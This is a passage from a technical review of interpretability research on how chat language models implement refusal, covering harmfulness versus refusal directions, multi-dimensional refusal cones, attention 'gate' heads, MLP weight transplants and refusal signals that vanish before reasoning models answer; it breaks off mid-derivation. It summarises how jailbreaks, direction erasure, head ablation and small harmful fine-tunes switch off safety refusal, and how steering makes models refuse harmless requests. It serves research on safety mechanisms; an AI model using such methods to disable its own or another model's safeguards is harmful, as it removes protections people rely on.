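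Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used chat models' mistakes to test whether activations reflect a request's harmfulness or the decision to refuse it. Chat models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones that sound alarming. For each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the researchers computed one average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which average the mistakes were closer to. A harmful request that the model answers should be closer to the first average if the activations reflect harm, and closer to the second if they reflect the decision to refuse.

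The mistakes mostly grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the user's request. At the last token of the chat template, just before the response begins, they grouped by whether the model refused. The template tokens also seem to affect the decision to refuse, since Llama-3 8B refused 96% of harmful requests with them and 59% without them.

Grouping is correlational, so Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and intervened on both it and the refusal direction. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, although the harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama-2 and Qwen2. To show that the two directions do different things, the researchers used a task in which recognizing harm and refusing lead to opposite words. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No"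 otherwise. The right answer for a harmless request is "No", which is also a word of refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". An intervention that only made the model more reluctant would not have changed the answer to "Certainly".

In the gate example, the harm signal $h$ and the refusal logit $r(h)$ are different quantities, so $h$ can be high without producing a refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that several kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, suppressed the refusal signal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal as well, so recognition can also fail. They then fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples to comply with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful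 requests, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed.

The average patterns look clear, but it is less clear how often a model registers harm in an individual request that it goes on to answer. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal and applied it to harmful requests that the models had accepted. It flagged 94% of them in Llama-2, but only 59% in Llama-3 and 55% in Qwen2, which are newer models. The detector flagged a request if its signal fell on the harmful side of zero, and a better cutoff might have found more.

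The separation also varies with depth. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions are closely coupled in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and diverge most in the late layers. In models that write out their reasoning before answering, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that harmfulness can be decoded throughout the reasoning, while the network produces most of the refusal signal where the answer starts.

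None of this proves that a model can answer the request. A person can recognize a question about explosives as dangerous without knowing any chemistry, and a model might do the same. Zhao and colleagues' result supports the gate account's separate claim that training can change the decision while leaving in place the recognition it depends on.

### One direction or several?

The title of the 2024 paper refers to a single direction, and later work has challenged that description.

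Wollschläger and colleagues looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They optimized a set of perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ and considered all their combinations with non-negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\}, \quad \text{without the zero vector}.$$

This set of directions is a cone. With $N = 1$ it is a single ray, and with $N = 3$ it is a solid wedge containing infinitely many directions. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested whether erasing them stopped refusals. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, the least effective directions in each cone got worse, especially in small models, so there is no clear cutoff for a cone's true dimension.

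Several directions could still be different handles on one mechanism. Perpendicular vectors don't interfere with each other within a layer, but later layers compute on what earlier layers leave behind. Wollschläger and colleagues found that when they erased one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker further on. They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are independent in this sense if, at every layer examined,

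$$\cos(x, \lambda) = \cos(x_{\text{without } \mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x, \mu) = \cos(x_{\text{without } \lambda}, \mu),$$

where $x$ is the normal activation and $x_{\text{without } \mu}$ is the activation in a run with $\mu$ erased throughout. Several directions came close to satisfying this and still influenced refusal, though later ones tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several of them together stopped more refusals than erasing one.

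That is good evidence that refusal in this model has more than one part. It doesn't show how much the model relies on each part on ordinary prompts, because optimization finds anything that can change the behavior. The researchers constructed inputs that suppressed one of the independent directions, so text can affect it, but users wouldn't normally write such strings. They also note that they optimized all their directions toward the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

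Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, assembled 11 sets of prompts covering different reasons to refuse. Some prompts were about crime or hate speech, while others were too incomplete to answer, beyond what the model can do, or based on the assumption that it has a body. For each set, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

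Adding the directions nevertheless had much the same effect. In Gemma, each of the 11 made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts that warranted refusal and at least 93% of the benign ones. The refusals differed in style, with some directions producing warnings about harm and others producing short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one control knob. The high percentages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is, because once a model refuses nearly everything, the directions have little room to differ. The direction for incomplete requests was also an exception in Qwen 7B, where it left the refusal rates at their starting level of about 50%.

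Erasing directions gave less uniform results, and the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. In the text, Joad and colleagues report that erasing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the non-safety prompts. On their combined test set, however, erasing that direction turned only 12.5% of refusals into answers in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama 3 and 1.8% in Gemma 2. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets raised those figures to 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. The mixture result is clearer and suggests that different kinds of refusal share a large common component.

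Experiments that only add directions tend to make a refusal mechanism look simpler than it is, because adding any one of several directions can be enough to cause refusal. Erasing directions can show that there are several. In another invented example, a harmful request activates three separate signals, each of which adds 2 to a refusal logit that starts at 1. The refusal logit reaches 7, and if the answer logit is 4, the model refuses with probability 0.95. Erasing one signal lowers the refusal logit to 5, and the probability of refusal falls to 0.73. Erasing two lowers the probability to 0.27. A harmless request activates none of the signals, but adding 6 along any one of them raises the refusal logit to 7, so the model again refuses with probability 0.95.

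### Backups for refusal

The sum in that example is fixed, but a network can also compensate when a researcher removes part of it. Studies using sparse autoencoders have found signs of this in refusal. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Each feature has its own direction, and many are easier to interpret than single neurons. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that most kinds of refusal share, along with many that belong to one kind, such as legal disclaimers. Two refusal directions may therefore differ because they mix the same features in different proportions.

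In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for features whose removal makes the model comply with a harmful request. They found 110 in Llama, but 77 of these were inactive on the prompts where they were supposed to matter. Removing only the other features eliminated far fewer refusals than removing all 110, even though removing an inactive feature should do nothing. They infer that the inactive features are backups that switch on when others are suppressed, a form of self-repair that researchers call the hydra effect.

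It isn't clear that these backups detect harm. In Llama, 74% of them became active on tokens in the prompt's fixed format, and nearly all of those did so on the marker that opens the text. That marker comes before the request, and attention heads only use information from the current and earlier tokens, so activations there can't depend on what the user asks. The features active there must be reacting to the intervention itself rather than recognizing a dangerous request. The backups may still affect refusal. When Prakash and colleagues switched them on in Gemma, the model described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher settings refused to discuss it.

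The feature labels may also be unreliable. Most of the features that influenced refusal had automatic descriptions about programming or punctuation. Human annotators who judged which kinds of harm the features related to agreed with the activation-based labels only 13% of the time. Prakash and colleagues also cite a finding that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. The number of features involved in refusal therefore depends partly on the autoencoder.

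### Is the gate still thin?

The number of dimensions needed to control refusal can differ from the number the model uses, so whether refusal is one-dimensional depends on which is counted. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) measured the number needed for control. It defined the steering dimensionality of a behavior as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably both cause and suppress it, beyond which more dimensions add little. For refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, that number was one. Three methods of extracting a direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well, which fits the cones described by Wollschläger and colleagues.

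The result was different when a prompt instructed the models to decline every request. They then declined harmless requests too, and even five dimensions weren't enough to control this behavior reliably. A chat model thus has at least two ways to refuse, and the one that safety training shaped is easier to control.

These results fit a revised version of the thin-gate claim, in which "thin" means that changing one or a few dimensions can stop most safety refusals while leaving the model's other abilities nearly intact. Five dimensions are still very few in a residual stream, which has 1,536 in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model Wollschläger and colleagues tested and 5,120 in the largest. The additional directions therefore make the gate more complex, but it is still much smaller than the knowledge behind it.

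Calling the gate "thin" is misleading if it suggests that the gate is simple. The refusal direction is where the outcome of a longer computation becomes easy to change. That computation includes recognizing harm in many kinds of requests, which involves components across several layers. In Gemma 2 2B, Prakash and colleagues removed features from a pool of more than 2,500 and stopped only about a third of refusals. That may reflect the limits of their method, but it fits poorly with a mechanism that has one simple part.

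Nearly all the evidence against the view that a single direction controls refusal comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and even the original result was tested only on models up to 72 billion. Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for larger proprietary models. Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones, so the number of ways to control refusal may well grow with scale.

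## Which parts of the network turn refusal on?

Erasing the refusal direction shows that whether a model refuses depends on that direction, but it doesn't show which attention heads and MLPs produce it. To find them, researchers have to trace the computation from the layers where the model detects a sensitive request to the token where its response begins.

### The same recognition, different responses

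*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) used political censorship as a test case because models differ widely in how they handle the same sensitive topics. Frank wrote 24 questions on subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, paired each with a comparable question unrelated to the Chinese Communist Party, and trained linear probes to tell the two kinds apart.

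Every probe reached 100% accuracy on its training questions, but so did probes trained on shuffled labels. With only 48 examples and thousands of dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any two groups. Frank therefore trained probes on all the topics but one and tested them on the one left out. Shuffled labels give accuracy near chance in this test, while the real labels gave between 93.8% and 99.0% in the four models below. The table also shows human labels for 32 Chinese-language responses from each model. Raters could give a response more than one label.

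| Model | Probe accuracy on unseen topics | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Qwen and Phi had the same probe accuracy, yet Qwen mostly repeated propaganda and Phi mostly evaded the question. Recognizing the topic therefore doesn't determine the response. The probe accuracies are somewhat inflated because Frank picked the best layer for each model after seeing the results. In a range of middle layers chosen in advance, accuracy averaged 79% for GLM-4 and 83% for Phi, which is lower but still well above chance.

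Different models may also know different things, so a wrong answer could reflect ignorance instead of a learned policy. A comparison within one model avoids this problem. GLM-Z1-9B gave detailed, factual answers to all 32 political questions in English but refused some questions on the same topics in Chinese. The model evidently had the knowledge, and the language of the question affected whether it answered.

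Frank also erased the direction for political sensitivity in four models. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but began to confuse events, for instance substituting Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen, so in that model the direction seems to carry knowledge of the topic as well as a signal to censor it. Frank reports that the other three models answered accurately after the erasure, but the number of fully accurate responses rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, which is weak evidence that the erasure released hidden knowledge.

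### Four ways to look for a gate

In a second study, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the attention heads that connect recognition to refusal in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. Frank proposes that a gate head at intermediate depth responds to the sensitive content and starts the process, and that amplifier heads in later layers strengthen the signal toward refusal. This gate is a single head, so it is narrower than the gate in the wrapper account, which would also include the amplifiers and any MLPs that contribute.

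Frank began with attribution to the output. Each component adds a vector $x_c$ to the residual stream, and each word has a vector $u$ that the model uses to calculate its logit. Leaving out a normalization step, the component's direct push toward refusal is

$$A_c = x_c^\top (u_{\text{refusal}} - u_{\text{answer}}),$$

where $u_{\text{refusal}}$ is an average over typical refusal words and $u_{\text{answer}}$ belongs to the first meaningful word of the model's answer to the matched control question. Frank compared this number between sensitive prompts and their controls, for every head.

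In the second method, Frank took one head at a time, weakened the part of its output along the recognition direction, and measured whether the model moved toward answering normally.

Activation interchange, a form of activation patching, replaced a head's whole activation with the one from the matched prompt. To detect small effects, Frank took the model's own answer to the control question and measured how improbable the model found it after each prompt. Let $\ell(p)$ be the average negative log-probability per token of that answer after prompt $p$, with $s$ for the sensitive prompt and $c$ for the control. Then

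$$G = \ell(s) - \ell(c), \qquad N_h = \ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c), \qquad S_h = \ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c).$$

The gap $G$ is how much less probable the ordinary answer becomes when the question is sensitive. Necessity, $N_h$, is how much of the gap disappears when head $h$ gets its activation from the control prompt. Sufficiency, $S_h$, is how much of the gap appears in the control run when $h$ gets its activation from the sensitive prompt. Frank reports both as percentages of $G$.

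The last method, knockout, removed the suspected gate head entirely to see whether later heads then contributed less to refusal.

### Why attribution missed the gate

In Qwen3-8B, the four methods pointed to head 17 in layer 17. But this head ranked only 292nd of 1,152 in the test that attributed the output to individual heads, and contributed less than 1% of the total.

A head can matter without ranking high in attribution. Suppose a gate head adds 0.05 to the refusal logit directly and also sends a signal to ten later components, causing each to add 0.6. The refusal logit rises by 6.05 in total, but attribution assigns the gate less than 1% of that because it counts only what the gate adds directly, not what it causes other components to add. Removing the gate would eliminate the whole 6.05.

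The real head is much less powerful than the one in the example. In the one-head-at-a-time intervention, it came sixth, closing 1.8% of the gap, while head 7 in layer 22 came first with 8.8%. The real head stood out only under interchange, where it had the best combination of necessity and sufficiency. Frank checked this against 10,000 random reassignments of the signs in the data, and none produced a combined score as high, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. But interchange covered only the ten heads that did best in the previous test, so a stronger trigger could be among the other 1,142.

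The head's attention pattern fits its proposed role. On sensitive prompts, the head attends mostly to the word that names the topic, while on matched controls it attends to punctuation. The recognition signal forms in layers 15 and 16, just before the head runs. The later amplifier heads attend mostly to formatting tokens, which is expected if they strengthen a signal that earlier components wrote there.

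### How much does one head matter?

The table shows the interchange results for the suspected gate head in each model, based on 120 pairs of prompts, and the number of later heads that pushed less toward refusal when Frank knocked out the gate.

| Model | Gate head | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
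| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

These percentages are small, but they aren't shares of refusal, because part of the gap probably comes from the change of subject. The model's answer to the control question would become less probable after a question on another subject even if the model never refused anything. This matters most for Qwen, which in a separate test refused outright only 9 of 120 political prompts, 8 of them about Tiananmen.

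The knockout results show that later heads depend only partly on the gate. In a smaller test on 20 prompt pairs, removing Qwen's gate head reduced the contributions of later heads by 10.5% on average, while removing one of ten randomly chosen heads at similar depths reduced them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. In each of the three models, one of the later heads contributed more to refusal after the knockout. In Phi this was head 13 in layer 16, which Frank elsewhere calls the model's top amplifier. This wouldn't happen if the gate simply drove the amplifiers, but it might if the network compensates for lost parts.

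The more important test is whether the model still refuses. Frank intervened on different groups of heads in Phi-4-mini, gave it harmful requests, and had human raters label 33 responses per condition without knowing which condition each came from. Phi refused in all 33 cases without intervention and in 32 when Frank intervened on the gate head. Intervening on five heads in the gate's layer left 30 refusals, as did intervening on seven heads in layer 16. Intervening on ten heads spread over several layers had the largest effect, leaving 8 refusals, while an older selection of 26 heads left 14. So the choice of heads matters more than their number, perhaps because some heads suppress refusal.

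In Gemma, an intervention on all the selected groups of heads only reduced refusals from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, by an automated count, even though Gemma's gate head had the highest necessity of the three. An effect on internal measurements therefore doesn't guarantee an effect on responses. For Qwen, Frank didn't test whether removing the gate head changes what the model writes.

Frank also ran the first three methods, without the knockout, on nine other models with up to 72 billion parameters. The best candidate heads had necessity between 1.0% and 4.7%. In each of four comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same generation, the strongest single head had less effect in the larger model. When Frank presented requests in an encoded form, both the recognition signal and the gate's measured effect fell sharply, which suggests that the gate depends on recognition in earlier layers.

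### Which weights carry refusal?

Frank's search focused on attention heads, but MLPs also contribute. In Qwen, MLPs accounted for about 23% of the direct push toward refusal on varied political prompts and about 61% on prompts about a single topic. On one internal measure, swapping the activations of the most influential MLP layers had several times the effect of swapping the gate head's.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied some of the trained weights from a safety-trained model into the original model and measured how many refusals this produced. Because the two models have the same architecture, any change in behavior must come from the copied weights.

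Their larger test used RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and 100 harmful requests that the trained model had refused and the original had answered. Copying all the MLP weights from the trained model made the original refuse 61 of them, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. In a second pair, based on Llama-3.1-8B, MLPs also accounted for most of the transfer, with 21 refusals against 5 for attention on one set of 30 requests.

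MLPs hold most of the weights in each layer of these models, so the MLP transplant also copied a larger share of whatever safety training had changed. This makes it harder to attribute the difference to the function of MLPs alone. Between them, the two transplants account for at most 69 refusals, while the safety-trained model had refused all 100 requests when the researchers selected them. Some refusals therefore seem to need both the attention changes and the MLP changes.

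With the MLP weights, the model also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 2 for the attention weights. The transplanted MLPs may trigger refusal too readily when they run with attention heads that training didn't adjust to them. But the safety-trained model also tended to refuse these requests wrongly, so the MLPs may have carried over its mistakes.

To find out which MLPs mattered, Zong and colleagues divided them into blocks of four layers and added the blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most. The block covering layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, across two model pairs and three sets of requests. They conclude that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network. But two of the six searches give weaker support, because a tiebreaker based on other safe answers decided the order. In one, four other blocks did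 equally well on refusals, and in the other, no block produced any refusal by itself.

The block also has little effect alone. In the larger test it produced 13 refusals out of 100, only slightly more than the 11 from layers 20 to 23. Six blocks together produced 64, and adding the seventh lowered the number to 61, so the blocks' effects don't simply add up. Transplanting whole layers gave different results, which also varied between the two pairs. In the RealSafe pair, the second half of the layers transferred more refusals than the first, 44 against 24. In the Llama pair, the first half transferred 18 of 30 on one set and the second half none.

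Zong and colleagues note that their method locates where the relevant information is stored and doesn't explain how the model computes with it.

### Refusal signals that drop before the answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so a tendency to refuse can develop and then disappear before the answer begins. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, then applied it to every token of the reasoning. In several models that often comply with harmful requests, the predicted probability of refusal rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and fell abruptly at the fixed tokens that mark the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

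Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff and interpret it as the suppression of an intention to refuse. But they trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and normal responses from ordinary conversations, so it could score well by detecting harm. Zhao and colleagues distinguish recognizing harm from deciding to refuse, and the plateau may show only that the model still recognizes a request as harmful, not that it was about to refuse.

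The interventions show that something at the end of the reasoning works against refusal. Yin and colleagues found a small number of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, whose output lowered the probe's score at the cliff. Switching off about 3% of the heads reduced the share of harmful responses from around 30% on direct harmful requests to below 10% in the two models they used for this test. Shortening the reasoning also made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent. They didn't examine MLPs, so the heads may be only part of the cause.

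They also fine-tuned the models on 700 examples with especially large drops. Harmful responses to direct requests fell to 5.0% in one model and 3.0% in the other, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% after training on the full set of about 40,000 examples. The small amount of training needed suggests that the models could already recognize most of these requests and mainly had to learn to refuse them.

One of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is also the original model in Zong and colleagues' larger test. In that model, switching off a few late attention heads brings refusals back, and so does importing MLP weights from a related safety-trained model. A successful repair therefore doesn't identify the component that caused the failure, because changes to different components can compensate for it.

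Refusal also seems to develop over several tokens in some models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the MLPs. Adding a harmfulness direction in one layer for a single step raised the probability of refusal words in the next two layers or so, but the effect vanished by the output. Adding it again at every generated token brought refusals back. Many of the head and MLP studies examine only the last token of the prompt, so they could miss this part of the process.

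### Is the gate local or spread out?

The studies seem to disagree about whether attention heads or MLPs turn refusal on, largely because they measure different things. A weight transplant finds components that safety training changed. Interchange finds components whose activations carry relevant information on a particular prompt, including components that training did not change. Attribution finds components that directly push the output toward the words of a refusal.

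These could all be parts of one process. An attention head that safety training barely changed might carry the harm signal from the request to the last token. There, retrained MLPs in the middle layers would turn it into a signal to refuse, which late components would turn into "I'm sorry". Zong's method would find the middle MLPs, interchange would find the head, and attribution would find the late components.

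*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* directly supports part of this account. In 18 fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, early attention layers contributed most to the separation between harmful and harmless requests, while MLPs contributed more than attention to the preference for refusal words. Altering attention in earlier layers shifted this preference. Resetting the later MLPs to their normal outputs removed much more of that shift than resetting the later attention layers did, so much of attention's influence passed through the MLPs.

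The same study places this work in later layers than Zong and colleagues do. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive push toward refusal, compared with 23% in the corresponding base models. But the researchers calculated these figures by converting every layer's activations into word scores with the matrix that the model applies only after the last layer. A middle layer that triggers refusal without yet favoring particular words could score low on this measure. Some late components also seem to affect mainly the wording of refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing a set of features at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B changed some refusals from first-person statements into third-person warnings about the danger.

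A fourth approach is to find the components that write the refusal direction. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) erased the direction from the outputs of selected attention layers and MLPs before the layer where it has most effect. In four models, erasing it from 28% to 48% of the components before that layer reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect of erasing it from the residual stream. In Phi-4-mini, the selected components included only two attention layers, and one was layer 13, which contains Frank's gate head. The agreement is encouraging, but the layer also contains many other heads that could explain it. In Gemma-2-2B, the method covered only the layers before Frank's gate, so it couldn't confirm or contradict Frank's result.

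Siu and colleagues also found that attention supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests along this direction, while some MLPs reduced it. This is compatible with Zong and colleagues' result, because the component that supplies most of a signal need not be the one that safety training changed most.

Frank's gate heads are about 40% to 55% of the way through their networks, and Zong and colleagues' preferred block is about 25% to 43% of the way through, so the depths agree only roughly. The two studies used different models, and neither shows that the gate heads and the block belong to the same mechanism.

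The evidence more consistently suggests that refusal depends on many parts of the network rather than one. Frank's strongest result came from ten heads across several layers, Zong and colleagues needed most of the MLP blocks, and Siu and colleagues needed at least a quarter of the components they considered. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that 67 heads were needed to account for 80% of attention's contribution to the decision in OLMo-3, although they all wrote into a space of only about 13 dimensions. A gate that occupies few dimensions of activation space but is spread across many components would explain why erasing one direction can stop most refusals while removing one head usually stops almost none.

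## Was the refusal gate built by fine-tuning or inherited from pretraining?

Fine-tuning adds no heads or MLPs, so only the way they work together can be new. If the gate comes from pretraining, the base model should already tend to refuse harmful requests, through much the same mechanism as the chat model. If fine-tuning built the gate, the base model might detect a harmful request but have no reliable way to turn that detection into a refusal.

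### Base models also refuse

In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They put each request into a simple dialogue format and counted the responses that began with a typical refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, while the chat models built from them refused 90%. Fine-tuning therefore strengthened a tendency to refuse that the base models already had.

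It makes sense that a base model would sometimes refuse, since a refusal is a plausible next line when a text shows someone asking an assistant for something harmful. The refusal rate depends heavily on how the prompt sets the scene. In an informal check, the older base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare dialogue format, but all of them after an introduction describing a helpful, polite assistant. A figure like 48% shows that a base model can refuse, but it is weak evidence of how often it would do so in other settings.

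However, these base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot text, and so inherited their refusals from another model's fine-tuning. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted many of its transcripts online, including refusals. Developers also shape their pretraining data. Google filtered Gemma 2's data to reduce unsafe text, and the data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instruction-following examples and text written by earlier Qwen models.

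LLaMA 1 is useful here because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Some of LLaMA's refusals were statements that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Ordinary web text contains plenty of people saying they can't help with something, so pretraining on older text can probably produce refusals of a kind, though they don't look much like the ones safety training produces.

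Developers can also instill safety behavior deliberately during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested base models whose pretraining included regular reflections on safety. Before any supervised fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary base model, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% against models trained with two versions of the method. So a refusal mechanism in a base model needn't have come from predicting ordinary text.

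### Moving refusal directions between models

Researchers can test whether a base model and its chat version refuse in the same way by comparing their refusal directions or applying one model's direction to the other. In an early comparison of this kind, Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from a chat model and measured its cosine similarity with the base model's activations. The similarity was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat model. They inferred that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it for refusal.

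The 2024 experiment on base models went further by adding a refusal direction to them. Whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model, the base models then refused more than 88% of the harmful requests. In Qwen and Gemma, erasing the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals, and the researchers concluded that fine-tuning mostly strengthened a mechanism these two models already had. In LLaMA 1, however, erasing the direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. Erasing the base model's direction didn't stop Vicuna from refusing either, but erasing Vicuna's own direction did.

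*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base and fine-tuned models more systematically, using pairs from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The refusal direction differed between a base model and its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had only a limited effect in the fine-tuned model.

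Other properties carried over much better. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar before and after fine-tuning, and it worked in either model. Du and colleagues also patched activations for factual knowledge between the base and fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned model could nearly always use the base model's representation of a fact, but the reverse often failed. This would make sense if fine-tuning preserves old representations and adds new ones. Refusal transfers in the opposite direction, so it doesn't seem to be inherited the way facts are.

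One explanation is that the chat model inherited one part of the gate from pretraining and gained the other in fine-tuning. The base model's later layers may already be able to turn a certain internal state into a refusal, which would explain why the chat model's refusal direction works in the base model. But the base model may lack a reliable way to enter that state when it reads a harmful request. Because it often doesn't refuse, much of its own "refusal direction" could reflect the subject matter of the prompts.

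Successful transfer into the base model is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chat model's direction could produce refusals simply by raising the probability of words such as "sorry", even if the base model never uses that direction itself. Erasing the direction is a better test, which the Qwen and Gemma base models passed and LLaMA 1 didn't.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model that already refuses gets more refusal training. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model can't answer, such as what a fictional character's phone number is. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts, with one prompt for each kind of refusal and an answerable counterpart to each. They then computed a direction for each kind in three chat models, before and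 after further training on both kinds of refusal.

The extra training raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 21% to 69%, but the peak cosine similarity between the two directions only fell from 0.79 to 0.75. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity was 0.71 before the training and 0.70 after it. Classifiers trained on safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals better than classifiers trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals, by a similar margin before and after the training.

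Son and colleagues sometimes call the untuned versions "base" models, but all of them had already been through instruction training, so the result doesn't show what pretraining produces. The study also compares two directions within each model, and both could have rotated together during training without changing the angle between them. It does suggest that how often a model refuses can change a lot without a large reorganization of how the model represents refusal. The overlap between the two kinds of refusal also makes it conceivable that safety training builds on an older tendency to say "I don't know", which would fit LLaMA 1's claims of incompetence, but nobody has traced that development through training.

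### A weak precursor in OLMo-3

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* makes the most detailed case that fine-tuning builds the gate. In it, Orion Reblitz-Richardson followed the development of OLMo-3-7B. The model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released checkpoints from both pretraining and fine-tuning, so researchers can see when a representation forms.

Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction in the finished chat model at the template token just before its answer, and used harmful and harmless requests to compute a corresponding "proto-refusal" direction in the base model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.155, which Reblitz-Richardson compared with several other values for context.

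| Directions compared in OLMo-3 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated directions, chance level | 0.012 |
| Random directions matched to the model's activations, 95th percentile | 0.070 |
| Base model's proto-refusal direction and the final gate | 0.155 |
| Moral subspace before and after supervised fine-tuning | 0.757 |
| Moral subspace late in pretraining and at its end | 0.999 |

The moral subspace is a set of three directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson compares its value of 0.999 with the refusal gate's 0.155, but the 0.999 compares two stages of pretraining, while the 0.155 spans fine-tuning. The fair comparison is with the moral subspace's value across fine-tuning, 0.757. That corresponds to a rotation of about 40 degrees, compared with about 81 degrees for refusal. The difference is still large, but smaller than the one between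 0.999 and 0.155.

When Reblitz-Richardson repeatedly split the 800 prompts in half and computed each direction separately on each half, the results agreed almost perfectly, so a noisy estimate can't explain the low value. Across 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the base model's direction settled into its final form without drifting toward the eventual gate, and the similarity between them stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

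Activations also vary less along the finished gate's direction than along nearly all of the random directions used for comparison. The base model's direction is more ordinary, with variance at about the 37th percentile. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as fine-tuning having placed refusal in a direction that the model hardly used for anything else. In Jain and colleagues' synthetic experiments, safety training likewise wrote mostly into directions that the layer had used little.

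Many components write to this channel, including the 67 heads that make up 80% of attention's contribution. The most influential head accounts for only 11.7% of that contribution, and MLPs supply about 38% of everything written to the channel. So fine-tuning probably didn't build the gate by repurposing a single head. But the measurements come from the chat model, so they don't show how many of those heads already pushed the base model toward refusal.

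Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, gives a possible reason why training would produce such a direction. Suppose a training example teaches the model to begin its refusal with the word $r$. The loss is $-\log p(r)$, and the change in the final activation $h$ that reduces it fastest is

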